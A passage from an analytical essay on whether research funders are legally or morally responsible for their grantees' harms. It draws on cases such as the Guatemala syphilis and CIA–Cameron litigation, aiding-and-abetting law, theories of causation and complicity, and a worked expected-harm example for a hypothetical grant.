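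Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson joined the ruling and wrote separately "with some sadness". He placed the experiments among a series of abuses by the US government, which had "directed, funded, staffed, and executed" them while American prosecutors were trying Nazi doctors at Nuremberg. He warned against spreading liability widely to compensate the victims of a terrible wrong. He also noted that the plaintiffs had no evidence that anyone had consulted the foundation about the experiments or told it about the methods, a point the main opinion had not stressed. Knowledge would have weakened the foundation's position, but it would not by itself have met the purpose test for aiding and abetting.

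### What the victims received

President Obama apologised to Guatemala's president in 2010. The US health department later promised about $1.8 million for treating sexually transmitted diseases in Guatemala and for training in research ethics. After the 2024 ruling, Lombardo wrote in *Victims Again Litigation Ends on the US Public Health Service Syphilis Studies* that he had found no record that this money, or any compensation for the families, had reached the country.

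Lombardo, who advised the presidential commission on the experiments and gave evidence in the lawsuit, argues that the suit left many of the people involved worse off. Some travelled up to five hours by bus to be tested for syphilis and said they never received their results. The plaintiffs' own lawyer confirmed that one of their medical experts had given false testimony. A former school director admitted that she had certified pupils' attendance without records, and that one man was already dead when he supposedly gave her his sworn statement. By March 2019, according to Lombardo, the lawyers were proceeding with fewer than a hundred plaintiffs, although the appeal judges still counted 842.

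The plaintiffs lost on agency, not because of these problems. But the problems make the case a poor guide to how a court would rule if it had good evidence against a funder. The trial judge wrote that any proof of the defendants' complicity had been "lost to the sands of time". Victims will often lack such proof when governments conceal research harms for decades.

### The CIA and Ewen Cameron's patients

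In the 1950s the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid for research on brainwashing through a programme called MKULTRA. The agency set up a charity, the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, to hide where the money came from. About a year later John Gittinger, a CIA employee, read an article by Ewen Cameron, a psychiatrist in Montreal, and invited him to apply for a grant.

In his grant application, Cameron proposed to break down patients' habits with "particularly intensive" electric shocks, sensory isolation and many days of drugged sleep, then play them a recorded message over and over. He also proposed giving them LSD. The CIA approved the grant in March 1957 and paid until 1960. Nine of his patients from those years later sued the US government. They had agreed to treatment in various ways, but none knew that it might be an experiment.

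Judge John Garrett Penn of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to end most of *Orlikow v. US* (1988) before trial. The two sides still disagreed about whether Cameron's methods were acceptable medicine and when some patients could have discovered the CIA's role. Penn dismissed only one patient's claim as too late.

The patients accused the CIA of its own negligence, in paying for dangerous experiments on people and in failing to supervise the employees who chose Cameron, so they did not have to prove that he was the agency's agent. This gave them a major advantage over the Guatemalan plaintiffs, who were trying to hold Rockefeller liable for what Soper had done. The CIA's position was also worse than EcoHealth's, because the CIA had invited the application, which described the procedures. Its potential victims were the patients of one psychiatrist, so a judge had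 no reason to fear millions of claims.

The government settled with the patients before trial, in October 1988, for $750,000 and without admitting liability. No appeal court reviewed Penn's reasoning.

### When the US government can be sued as a funder

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for the negligence of its employees, with several exceptions that Burrows (2008) summarises for Congress in *Federal Tort Claims Act*. The most important one for funders covers "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve policy judgment, even bad ones. If an agency weighs the likely benefits of a risky research programme against its dangers and decides to fund it, victims usually cannot sue over that choice.

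Penn reasoned that the exception did not protect the CIA because Congress could not have meant it to cover conduct as extreme as the patients alleged, and because an agency has no authority to gather intelligence by unconstitutional or outrageous methods. He also distinguished the policy of studying brainwashing from careless supervision of the staff who picked Cameron. After a death in an earlier project, the CIA's director had said that such work needed adequate medical supervision, and an official who ignores a fixed standard is not making a policy choice.

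Later Supreme Court rulings have made a case like this harder to bring, and Cameron's patients would probably lose today. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the court held that the exception can cover routine decisions as well as high-level ones if they involve policy judgment. The government is also immune from claims that arise in a foreign country. In *Orlikow*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that this immunity did not apply, although the patients were injured in Canada. But in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled that it covers every injury suffered abroad, even if officials made the harmful decision in Washington.

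Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Orleans* (1976), victims in most cases cannot hold the federal government liable for what its grantee did. A boy was hurt in a car crash on an outing that a local anti-poverty organisation had arranged. All the organisation's money came from a federal agency, which also imposed detailed rules on it and had once withheld funds until the organisation replaced its chairman. The justices held that the organisation was still an independent contractor because federal officials did not supervise its day-to-day operations. They added that it made no difference whether the money came as a contract or a grant.

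*Orleans* also suggests that a funder can impose considerable oversight without taking legal control. The justices relied on an earlier case in which the federal government could inspect a county jail that housed its prisoners but could not direct the jail's staff, and so was not liable for their negligence. They were interpreting a federal statute, not deciding whether a private foundation owes anyone a duty of care, but they noted that Ohio used the same test to tell an employee from an independent contractor. This may give some reassurance to a private foundation worried that safety audits would make it responsible for a laboratory's staff.

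The government can still be liable for its own carelessness in hiring a contractor. The court allowed such liability in *Dickerson, Inc. v. United States*, a case about hazardous military waste described in the Environmental Law Reporter. Under the state law in that case, someone who hires a contractor for inherently dangerous work can be negligent for failing to protect other people from it. A plaintiff could make the same argument about dangerous research, but would have to overcome the discretionary-function exception.

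### Proximity in English law

English courts have reached similar results by asking about "proximity", meaning whether the defendant's relationship with the victim was close enough to create a duty of care. The leading case on research is *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 2006. The British Geological Survey, part of the council, had tested well water in Bangladesh for a British government aid project, but had not tested it for arsenic. Binod Sutradhar sued the council, saying that arsenic in his drinking water had made him ill.

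The judges unanimously dismissed his claim without a trial. The survey had no control over Bangladesh's water supply and no responsibility for making it safe. Its expertise did not create a duty to everyone who might have benefited from a better report. The council was more closely involved than most funders, since its own scientists had done the work. If it owed no duty to people in Sutradhar's position, the aid agency that paid for the survey would have been even harder to sue.

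But Sutradhar's complaint was that the survey had failed to reveal arsenic already in the water, and English courts are generally reluctant to impose liability for failing to protect someone. A laboratory that creates a new pathogen and lets it escape has created the danger itself. *Sutradhar* is most relevant to funders of safety testing, whose grantees might miss a danger that someone else created.

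### Helping someone else's wrong

A funder that had no control over a grantee could still be liable to a victim for aiding and abetting. The main American civil case on aiding and abetting is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Bernard Welch, a burglar, killed Michael Halberstam, a doctor, during a break-in. The woman who lived with Welch had kept his accounts and typed letters to the buyers of his stolen goods. She was not at the burglary and did not help plan a killing, but a federal appeals court in Washington held her liable for the death.

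The judges said that a plaintiff must prove that the main wrongdoer committed a wrong that caused injury, that the defendant was generally aware of having a role in something illegal or wrongful, and that the defendant knowingly gave substantial help. They judged whether help was substantial by six factors: the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship to the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. Welch's partner had helped him for years and must have known he was a criminal, and violence was a foreseeable result of his burglaries.

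In *Boim v. Holy Land Foundation for Relief & Development* (Seventh Circuit, 2008), the parents of David Boim sued several people and organisations in the United States that had given money to Hamas. Gunmen had shot Boim, an American teenager, at a bus stop near Jerusalem in 1996. His parents sued under a statute that lets Americans claim triple damages for international terrorism, and a jury put the damages at $52 million before tripling.

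Judge Richard Posner, writing for the majority, compared giving money to Hamas to giving a loaded gun to a child. The statute did not then mention aiding and abetting, but he reasoned that a donation could itself be an act of terrorism because a separate law made supporting terrorists a crime. A donor was liable if it knew that Hamas engaged in terrorism, or knew that this was quite likely and did not care. A donor that should have known but did not was only negligent, and so not liable under this statute.

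Foundations would have reason to worry if courts applied several of Posner's arguments more widely. Most of the donors had directed their money to Hamas's social services, but he thought this was no defence because money is fungible. A donation of $100,000 for clinics lets an organisation move $100,000 of its own from clinics to weapons. He also rejected the defence that nobody could trace the killing to a particular gift. If a hundred people each knowingly give $1,000 to a terrorist group, he wrote, each can be liable for a murder it commits, even if the group would have committed it without any one of their gifts.

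A funder makes much the same excuse when it says another donor would have provided the money. Judge Rovner, dissenting in part in *Boim*, objected that the majority had eliminated the requirement to prove causation rather than relaxed it. Her objection is especially strong outside terrorism, where most organisations that cause harm were not set up to do so. Posner himself called terrorism a special case. He also excluded groups such as the Red Cross and Doctors Without Borders, which treat the wounded regardless of which side they fought for.

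Posner's account of recklessness is relevant to research with a small chance of disaster. He pointed out that building a skyscraper may be more likely to kill a worker than throwing rocks from a bridge is to kill a motorist, but only the rock-throwing is reckless, because it has no worthwhile purpose. Taking a tiny risk can therefore be reckless if the possible harm is far out of proportion to the benefit. Most research has some benefit, so a plaintiff would have to show that the particular experiment offered very little.

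The court found one donor, Muhammad Salah, not liable because he had been in an Israeli jail throughout the relevant period. It also set aside the judgment against another donor, the Holy Land Foundation. Courthouse News reported that the Boims could collect from the American Muslim Society and the Quranic Literacy Institute.

### Culpable participation after *Twitter v. Taamneh*

In 2016 Congress added aiding and abetting to the terrorism statute and named *Halberstam* as the model. After a member of the terrorist group ISIS killed Nawras Alassaf at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, his family sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under the new provision. They argued that the companies knew ISIS was using their sites to recruit and raise money and had done too little to stop it. Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) reports that the Supreme Court unanimously defined aiding and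 abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" and held that the companies' failure to act was not substantial help.

The justices worried that ordinary merchants could otherwise become liable for any misuse of what they sold. They also held that a defendant must have helped with the particular wrong that injured the plaintiff, not just with the wrongdoer's activities in general, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the court effectively rewrote the test Congress had chosen.

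Like the social media companies, research funders deal with many parties and rarely want any of them to do harm. But a foundation picks its grantees rather than serving everyone who signs up. It reads a plan and pays for that plan in particular, so it would find it harder to say that its help was passive. The Transnational Litigation Blog makes a similar point about banks, which know more about their customers than social media companies know about their users.

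The larger obstacle for a victim is that the funder must have joined in a wrong. If a careful laboratory has an accident, there is no wrong that the funder could have helped with. Even if the laboratory was careless, the suit fails unless the funder knew about the carelessness when it paid.

### The end of new claims under the Alien Tort Statute

On 23 June 2026, in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, the Supreme Court ended the kind of claim that the Guatemalan plaintiffs had brought. Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement, alleged that the American company Cisco had built a surveillance system that Chinese officials used to find and torture believers. Six justices held that courts may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, so nobody can be liable under it for aiding and abetting violations of international law such as torture. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that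 creating rights to sue is a job for Congress, especially when a case may affect foreign relations.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had overruled *Sosa*, the Court's 2004 precedent, without admitting it. She stressed the allegation that Cisco had designed the system for the persecution and had promised in its Chinese marketing to serve that purpose. Even if Cisco knew what its customer was doing and meant to help, as alleged, it could not be sued under the statute. A foundation that deliberately paid for experiments like those in Guatemala would now have the same defence, although victims could still try ordinary tort claims under state or foreign law. The decision does not affect the terrorism statute, because Congress included liability for aiding and abetting in that law.

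### The cases compared

| Case and defendant | Knowledge | Control | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alvarez*: Rockefeller Foundation | No evidence it knew the methods | None over Soper's work | Not decided | Foundation won |
| *Orlikow*: US government | Application described the methods | CIA chose the project; Cameron ran it | Research on brainwashing | Most claims survived; $750,000 settlement |
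| *Orleans*: US government | Not at issue | Rules and power to withhold money, but no daily supervision | Not at issue | Government won |
| *Sutradhar*: UK research council | Did not test for arsenic | None over the water supply | Aid | Council won |
| *Halberstam*: burglar's partner | Knew of a criminal business | None over the burglary | To help the business | Liable |
| *Boim*: donors to Hamas | Knew of the terrorism or did not care | None needed | Charitable aims no defence | Two groups liable |
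| *Taamneh*: social media companies | Knew ISIS used their sites | Allegedly failed to remove ISIS | No intent to help ISIS | Companies won |
| *Cisco*: technology company | Allegedly knew of the persecution | Built the system; officials used it | Allegedly to help | Company won |

The defendants who lost did so because of what they themselves knew and did, even though none of them controlled the person who did the harm. In the ordinary negligence cases, by contrast, lack of control helped the defendants win.

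These cases are not a representative sample of funding disputes, because defendants tend to settle claims they expect to lose, and settlements leave no ruling for later courts to follow. In a footnote to *Cisco*, the Supreme Court observed that few plaintiffs had won a final judgment under the Alien Tort Statute but many more had obtained large settlements. Counting only judgments would therefore understate funders' legal risk. Settlements can overstate it, since a defendant with a good defence may still pay to avoid legal costs or embarrassment.

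### Variants of the example grant

Suppose the foundation in the example grant also lends the laboratory a senior scientist and keeps paying her salary. Under *Alvarez*, a court would ask who directed her work. Paying her salary would probably not make the foundation liable for her mistakes if she took orders only from the laboratory, but the foundation might be liable if she had to clear each experiment with it.

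Suppose that a program officer at a private foundation reads about a dangerous technique and invites its inventor to apply for a grant. The inventor proposes to try the technique on patients without telling them. The patients could argue, as Cameron's did, that the funder was careless in choosing to pay for the work. The foundation could not claim the government's immunity because it is private. People who later caught an infection from the patients would have a much weaker claim, especially in New York, because they would be strangers to the foundation.

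A foundation would be more exposed to liability if it learned of wrongdoing and kept paying. Suppose an inspector reports that the laboratory is breaking its containment rules, and the foundation sends the next instalment anyway, knowing that it will pay for the same experiments. If those breaches lead to a leak, the victims could argue that the foundation knowingly gave substantial help to a specific wrong. The foundation would reply that it wanted the research and not the breaches. That defence might well succeed, since the *Taamneh* standard is demanding. If it failed, a foundation that had provided 20% of the budget might not be able to limit its liability to 20% of the loss, because in many American states someone who knowingly helps another's wrong can owe the victims the full amount.

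If a federal agency made the same payment, the victims would first have to show that the decision involved no policy judgment. A written rule requiring the agency to stop funding after a failed inspection would help them a great deal, because officials have no discretion to ignore such a rule.

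## Moral arguments about causal contribution

Judges deciding whether a funder must pay usually ask what it controlled and what it knew. Moral philosophers can first ask whether funding research is a way of causing what the research causes. In one sense it is, because a laboratory could not operate, and so could not have a leak, without money. But a laboratory also needs electricity, and few people would blame the power company for a leak.

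Lawyers first ask whether an act contributed to the harm, then whether the contribution was of a kind that makes someone responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the usual test for contribution is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the act. That test fails if two hunters shoot a third through the heart at the same moment, since he would have died even if only one of them had fired.

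Some legal theorists therefore prefer the NESS test, under which an act contributes to a harm if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Each hunter's bullet passes this test, and so does a grant that paid for part of a disastrous experiment, even if another donor was ready to provide the money. On this test most funders contribute to what their grantees do, and the dispute is about how much their contribution matters.

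### A later person's free choice

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a principle that would excuse many funders from responsibility. Bazargan-Forward quotes their version in *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (2016). Under this principle, a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, provided that the second person intended the harm or was reckless about causing it and the two were not acting together. If a laboratory director knowingly switched off an alarm and a leak followed, a foundation could argue on this basis that the director, rather than its grant, caused the leak.

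Hart and Honoré thought that people who ask for the cause of something want to know what was abnormal. People don't usually explain a house fire by mentioning the oxygen in the room. Research normally has funding, so on this view the grant is part of the background, and the switched-off alarm explains the leak. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds support in experimental psychology for their theory's two main principles, abnormality and choice, though evidence that people reason this way does not show that they are right to do so.

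The principle is also narrower than it appears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law tends to make people bear more of the risk of acts they give others a reason to do than of acts they only give others an opportunity to do. A grant gives a laboratory both the means and a reason to run an experiment, while a published result gives a stranger only an opportunity to misuse it. Another person's choice may also not break the causal chain if it was predictable. In the English case *Dorset Yacht Company v Home Office* (1970), young offenders on an official outing vandalised some yachts, and their decision to do so did not free the Home Office from responsibility.

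Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, rejects the moral version of the principle altogether. In his main example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and believes there is an 80% chance that Omar will take revenge. Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone and does. Blomberg argues that Stringer is as much to blame for the killing as if he had fired a gun with the same chance of hitting.

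People who disagree may be assuming that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide, so that the more Omar bears, the less Stringer does. Blomberg rejects this assumption, and cites Michael Zimmerman's 1985 paper on intervening agents among the works that criticise it. If Blomberg is right, a foundation cannot reduce its own blame by proving that the laboratory was guilty. But Stringer intended the killing, whereas research funders hardly ever intend the harm their grantees cause. Blomberg suggests that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrong is also to blame for it, though not fully.

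Bazargan-Forward points out that a later choice can also reduce the risk the first person imposes, because the second person may never make that choice. Suppose that publishing a method creates a 1 in 100 chance that somebody tries to misuse it, and that an attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding. The publisher has imposed a risk of 1 in 10,000, while an attacker imposes a risk of 1 in 100. In the example grant, the 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster already includes any choices other people would have to make. A foundation that discounted its responsibility again because of those choices would be counting the same uncertainty twice.

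### Enabling harm

In *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place enabling harm between doing it and allowing it. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, describes their examples, in which a cart rolls downhill and injures a man named Bill. If Sue pushes the cart, she does harm. If it is already rolling and she fails to block it with a rock, she allows harm. If she removes a rock that would have stopped it, she enables harm, because she has acted but no complete causal process runs from her action to Bill.

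Barry and Øverland hold that people must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it. The same ranking applies to how much they must sacrifice to protect someone already in danger. On this view, a foundation that enabled a laboratory leak would owe the people at risk more than a rich bystander would, but less than the laboratory would.

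They base the ranking on an idea they call "giving rise to cost". If Sue had not been there, Bill would have been fine in the cases where she pushed the cart or removed the rock, but he would still have been harmed in the case where she failed to stop the cart. They also think people who do harm have more control over whether they give rise to cost than people who enable harm.

In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (2019), Barry gives the example of a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which uses them against its own people. The seller enables the harm, and Barry considers it particularly bad to knowingly give others the means of doing harm. A grant also supplies means, though it may pay for things with more harmless uses than weapons have, such as laboratory freezers.

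A grant may not count as enabling. Barry and Øverland explain a complete causal process partly in terms of energy and momentum, and do not try to extend their account to cases where those ideas do not apply. Woollard prefers a broader account, on which a donation made by internet banking can be part of an "intact sequence" leading to a result. If a grant is part of such a sequence, the foundation may have done harm. If it is not, Woollard's view is even more favorable to the foundation than Barry and Øverland's, because she treats all enabling as a form of allowing.

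The ranking is also a weaker guide to blame than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives Warren Quinn's example of police entering a home without permission. Police can justify this more easily than an ordinary citizen can, but an unjustified break-in by police is, if anything, worse. Similarly, a foundation might have more freedom to pay for risky work than a laboratory has to do it, and still deserve as much blame if it funds work it should not.

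### Joining a shared project

In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz's central principle is that someone who intentionally participates in the wrong that others do, or the harm they cause, is accountable for what they all do together. This accountability holds "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, 2018).

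Kutz illustrates joint action with a picnic. One person buys the wine and another buys the cheese, and each purchase makes sense only because both want a picnic. Because they share this aim, each can say "we did it" about the whole event. Foundations talk this way about research that succeeds, and on Kutz's view they must also do so about research that goes wrong.

Kutz's closest example to research funding concerns Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university laboratory on technology that will probably end up in weapons. The Defense Department pays for the work. Miriam says that she only works in the lab, but Kutz answers that what she does there makes no sense apart from the department's goal. The argument seems stronger for a funder. Miriam may care about the science or need the salary, but a foundation picks the project and pays only to make the research happen.

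Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, since some people are very good at deceiving themselves about their work. She would ask instead whether a person's account of their job is coherent, given the aims and rules of their institution. A program officer who claimed only to move money around would fail that test, because the job is to decide which research should happen.

A foundation's best reply to Kutz is that it joined a project to study a virus, not to release one. How much this helps depends on how broadly one describes the project. If the foundation approved a specific experiment, laboratory and set of precautions, and the virus escaped although everyone followed the plan, the participants caused the harm together. The reply is stronger if a technician stole a sample, because the theft was not part of the plan.

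The project would include almost everyone in the field if it were described as "advancing science". Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, thinks that scientists who build on each other's work may be engaged in a collective action, even when they compete. Kutz's principle would be hard to live by if it made all of them accountable for one laboratory's leak. It also does not distinguish a donor of $100 from a donor of $2 million, since both have participated.

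### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that people can be involved in others' wrongdoing in many ways, some worse than others. Their later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), limits complicity to secondary contributions that are at least potentially causal. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it.

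Lepora and Goodin hold that blame for complicity depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for contributing, how much it contributed, and how far it shares the wrongdoer's purpose. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of reading notes, responsibility depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily, knew it was contributing, and knew that the act was wrong. The size of a contribution depends on how central it was, how close it was to the wrong, and whether the contributor could reverse it or helped with the planning.

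Suppose two foundations each give $2 million to a laboratory that breaks its containment rules. One helped design the experiment, pays in instalments and has seen an inspector's report of the breaches. The other paid everything at the start, towards an experiment that was already under way, and has heard nothing since. The first is more complicit because it helped plan the work, could still withhold money and knows about the breaches. It can be complicit without wanting the breaches to happen. Lepora and Goodin hold that knowing contribution is enough, which makes their standard stricter on funders than the purpose test the Guatemalan plaintiffs faced in court.

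This account fits the way people argue about real funders better than the others do, but it cannot be used to calculate how responsible a funder is. Nobody knows how to weigh how central a contribution was against how much the contributor knew, so the account does not clearly rank a foundation that paid for most of the work against one that knew more about the danger. It may also excuse ignorant funders too easily. According to *What is complicity?*, a contributor who did not know that it was contributing, or that the act was wrong, is not complicit. A foundation could therefore avoid complicity by not asking questions, unless its ignorance is itself culpable.

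### Accidents, reckless grantees and misuse by outsiders

How well a funder can defend itself depends on how the harm came about. Bazargan-Forward contrasts two careless employees of a construction company. One forgets to set a bulldozer's parking brake before a gale, and the wind pushes it into someone's property. The other leaves the keys in a bulldozer, and a vandal drives it off and causes damage.

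A laboratory accident in which everyone followed the rules resembles the gale. Hart and Honoré's principle does not protect the foundation, because nobody chose to cause harm or to run a reckless risk of it. But under Lepora and Goodin's account the foundation is not an accomplice, because there was no wrong for it to contribute to. The foundation may still have done wrong itself if it paid for an experiment that was too dangerous even with every precaution. Kutz's principle covers harms as well as wrongs, so under it the foundation could also be accountable for an accident in which nobody was at fault.

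When a grantee is reckless, the foundation can argue that the grantee's choice caused the harm, but Hart and Honoré's principle excludes people who act together. A foundation and its grantee have agreed on a plan, so the dispute will be over whether the recklessness was part of it. A laboratory that skipped safety checks to save time probably departed from the plan. But if the foundation approved a budget with no money for safety checks, it can hardly claim to be surprised that the laboratory did none.

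Bazargan-Forward argues that if the vandal escapes, the owners of the damaged property can demand compensation from the employee who left the keys, but that the vandal has also wronged the employee by turning a careless mistake into a debt. Similarly, a foundation that negligently funded a reckless laboratory might have to compensate victims if the laboratory could not, and would then have a legitimate complaint against the laboratory.

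Funders have their best defence when outsiders misuse the research. Evans describes a 2001 experiment in which Australian scientists modified mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The new strain killed every vaccinated mouse, and its publication raised fears that someone could modify a human virus in the same way. An attacker who did so would be choosing freely and knowingly to kill, and would not be acting with the scientists or their funder. Evans also observes that a lone attacker is not part of any joint action, so Kutz's principle would not apply to the funder either.

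The remaining charge is that the funder enabled the harm. This charge is weak if the danger emerged unexpectedly from routine work, and much stronger if a foundation paid for a paper that it knew would work as instructions for causing harm. A funder that denies all responsibility for misuse because the harm depended on other people's choices should also give up credit for the lives its research saves. As Evans explains, a laboratory finding protects people only after manufacturers, regulators, doctors and many others have turned it into a vaccine.

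### "Someone else would have paid"

A foundation accused of funding a disaster may answer that refusing would have changed nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice losing a single bean, but they all go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. His argument is a good reply to a donor who says that its gift was too small to matter, but a weaker one to a donor who says that another would have given the same amount.

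In a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) on mistakes in "moral mathematics", Derek Parfit argued that when deciding what to do, you should consider the difference your act makes and not your share of the total. In one of his examples, four people can rescue a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people on your own while somebody else takes your place on the platform. If you counted your share of the miners, you would credit yourself with 25 lives and join the four, but everyone survives only if you save the ten.

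That seems to support the replaceable funder. But Parfit also described two people who shoot the same victim at the same time, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither makes a difference, yet they have plainly done something terrible. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. Barry reaches a similar conclusion about ten people who each dump waste in a river, fatally poisoning a woman downstream, when any five loads would have been enough to kill her. He writes that "we would rightly scoff" if one of them pleaded that she would have died anyway.

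The example grant differs from these cases because the other donors never paid, but would have if the foundation had refused. A closer parallel is Barry's example of Jill, who shoots Bob when Andy's shot would otherwise have hit him. Jill still harms Bob, and Andy does not. By the same reasoning, a replaceable foundation contributed to the disaster, and the donors who would have replaced it did not. But shooting Bob is wrong in itself, whereas funding research usually is not, so the comparison does not show that the foundation should have refused.

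The most favourable treatment of replaceability is William MacAskill's "Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference" (2014). MacAskill considered people who take well-paid jobs in morally controversial industries so they can give the money away. If they turned the job down, the employer would hire someone else, who would probably do the same work and give less to charity.

Funders can make a similar argument if they are more careful than the donors who would replace them. Suppose the project in the example grant has a 90% chance of going ahead without the foundation, with no extra safety measures. If the foundation refuses, the expected harm is 90% of $100 million, or $90 million. If it funds the project without conditions, the expected harm rises to $100 million. If it funds the project on condition that the laboratory takes precautions that halve the risk, the expected harm is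 $50 million, which is $40 million less than if it had refused.

Without such conditions, replaceability is a poor excuse, because it reduces a grant's effect on a project's benefits by as much as its effect on the harms. If a project does more harm than good on average, a foundation whose grant had a 10% chance of making it happen has still done damage on average, a tenth as much as if the project had depended entirely on the grant. And if the foundation was certain that others would pay for the same work, it had little reason to make the grant, except perhaps to free the other donors' money for something else.

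### Three answers for the example grant

In the example grant, a 1 in 10,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm gives an expected harm of $100 million. The foundation provided $2 million of the $10 million budget, and at least three ways of calculating its share of the expected harm are defensible. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that four other funders in exactly the same position provided the remaining $8 million.

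| Method | The foundation's share | Total for all five funders |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion of the budget (20%) | $20 million | $100 million |
| A 10% chance that the project would have died without the grant | $10 million | $50 million |
| The grant was decisive | $100 million | $500 million |

The methods disagree because they measure different things. The budget method considers only where the money came from, not what would have happened otherwise. The other two compare the actual world with one in which a single grant is missing and everything else stays the same. If the project needs all five grants, removing any one of them prevents the whole $100 million of expected harm, so the same $100 million is counted five times. If every funder is easy to replace, removing any one grant prevents very little, and most of the harm is attributed to no one. If there are six funders and five would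 have been enough, no single grant made a difference, so the total harm attributed to the funders is zero.

Budget shares add up to the whole only because they assign nothing to anyone who was not a funder, including the laboratory, which was also indispensable.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing a total among all the parties involved, with shares that always add up to that total. Each party's share is the difference it makes when it joins the others, averaged over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time. If a $100 million harm required both a laboratory and a foundation, each is assigned $50 million. If a second donor would have funded the laboratory had the first not done so, the laboratory's share rises to about $67 million and the two donors get about $17 million each. The second donor is therefore assigned a share of the harm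 even though it gave no money, which is a strange result if the shares are meant to measure blame.

Shares of blame don't need to add up to 100%. When five people rob a bank, the fifth robber does not make the other four less guilty. Compensation is different, because victims should not receive more than they lost. Even so, the common law usually makes everyone who contributed substantially to a loss liable for all of it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so a victim does not have to prove anyone's exact share.

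For a foundation deciding whether to make the grant, the relevant figure is $10 million, five times the size of the grant, provided that the foundation also counts only 10% of the project's benefits. The $20 million figure could help several funders agree on how to split the cost of insurance. If a disaster did cause a $1 trillion loss, a 20% share would be $200 billion, or 400 times the foundation's assets.

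### Restricted grants and general support

The examples so far assume that the foundation paid for the dangerous project directly, but many grants support an organisation as a whole. Suppose the project belongs to an institute with an annual budget of $100 million, and the foundation gives the institute $2 million to use as it likes. In proportion to the budget, the foundation has paid for 2% of everything the institute does, so its share of the project's $100 million expected harm is $2 million. If its share instead depends on the difference the grant made, the figure is $100 million if the institute would otherwise have dropped the project, and zero if it would only have postponed repairs to its car park.

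*Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) describes a suggestion by Barry and Øverland for cases where a contributor cannot tell whether its contribution mattered. They suggest that the reason not to contribute is the probability that the contribution will be one of the conditions that actually bring about the harm. A donor to a general fund could ask how likely its money is to help pay for the organisation's most dangerous activity.

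Restricting a grant to safe work does not always keep it from supporting dangerous work, because money is fungible, as Judge Posner argued about donations to Hamas's clinics. But a grant for a malaria study frees an institute's money for a dangerous project only if the institute would otherwise have paid for the study itself.

Fungibility can also weaken the case against the foundation. If the institute would have run the dangerous experiment with its own money, a grant restricted to that experiment in effect paid for whatever the institute did with the savings. The foundation could then argue that it made no difference to the risk. Kutz would still hold it accountable because it chose to join the project, and Lepora and Goodin would ask whether it had helped plan the work.

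A sole funder has less room to deny responsibility, but its grant is not always decisive. If the foundation had paid the full $10 million and no other donor was interested, all the methods would attribute $100 million of harm to it. If another donor had a 90% chance of stepping in, the budget method would still attribute $100 million to the foundation, but the expected difference it made would be only $10 million.

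### What depends on the facts

Argument alone can show that a grantee's guilt does not remove the funder's, and that a funder must count the harms of its grants the same way it counts their benefits. It probably cannot settle whether Kutz is right that people are responsible for joint projects even when their own contribution made no difference, because people who know all the same facts about a grant can still disagree with him.

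The 10% in the example, by contrast, is a factual claim that a foundation could try to check by following up the proposals it turned down and counting how many went ahead with other money. If 90 out of 100 did, 10% would be a reasonable first estimate. It might be too high, because the proposals a foundation rejects are often weaker than the ones it accepts and so less likely to find another backer. It might be too low if the foundation's approval attracts other donors. If a respected foundation gives the first $2 million, that may be the reason the other $8 million arrives, in which case its 20% share of the budget greatly understates its contribution.

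## Foreseeability and due diligence: what a funder must find out

A foundation that never looked into a laboratory's safety record can truthfully say after a leak that it did not know about the danger. In the New York cases, its failure to look would not have counted against it, because the judges held that foreseeability alone does not create a duty of care. Morally, its ignorance excuses it only to the extent that it had good reasons for not looking.

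Tax law requires American private foundations to look into some grantees before paying them, but the requirement has little to do with safety.

### Expenditure responsibility

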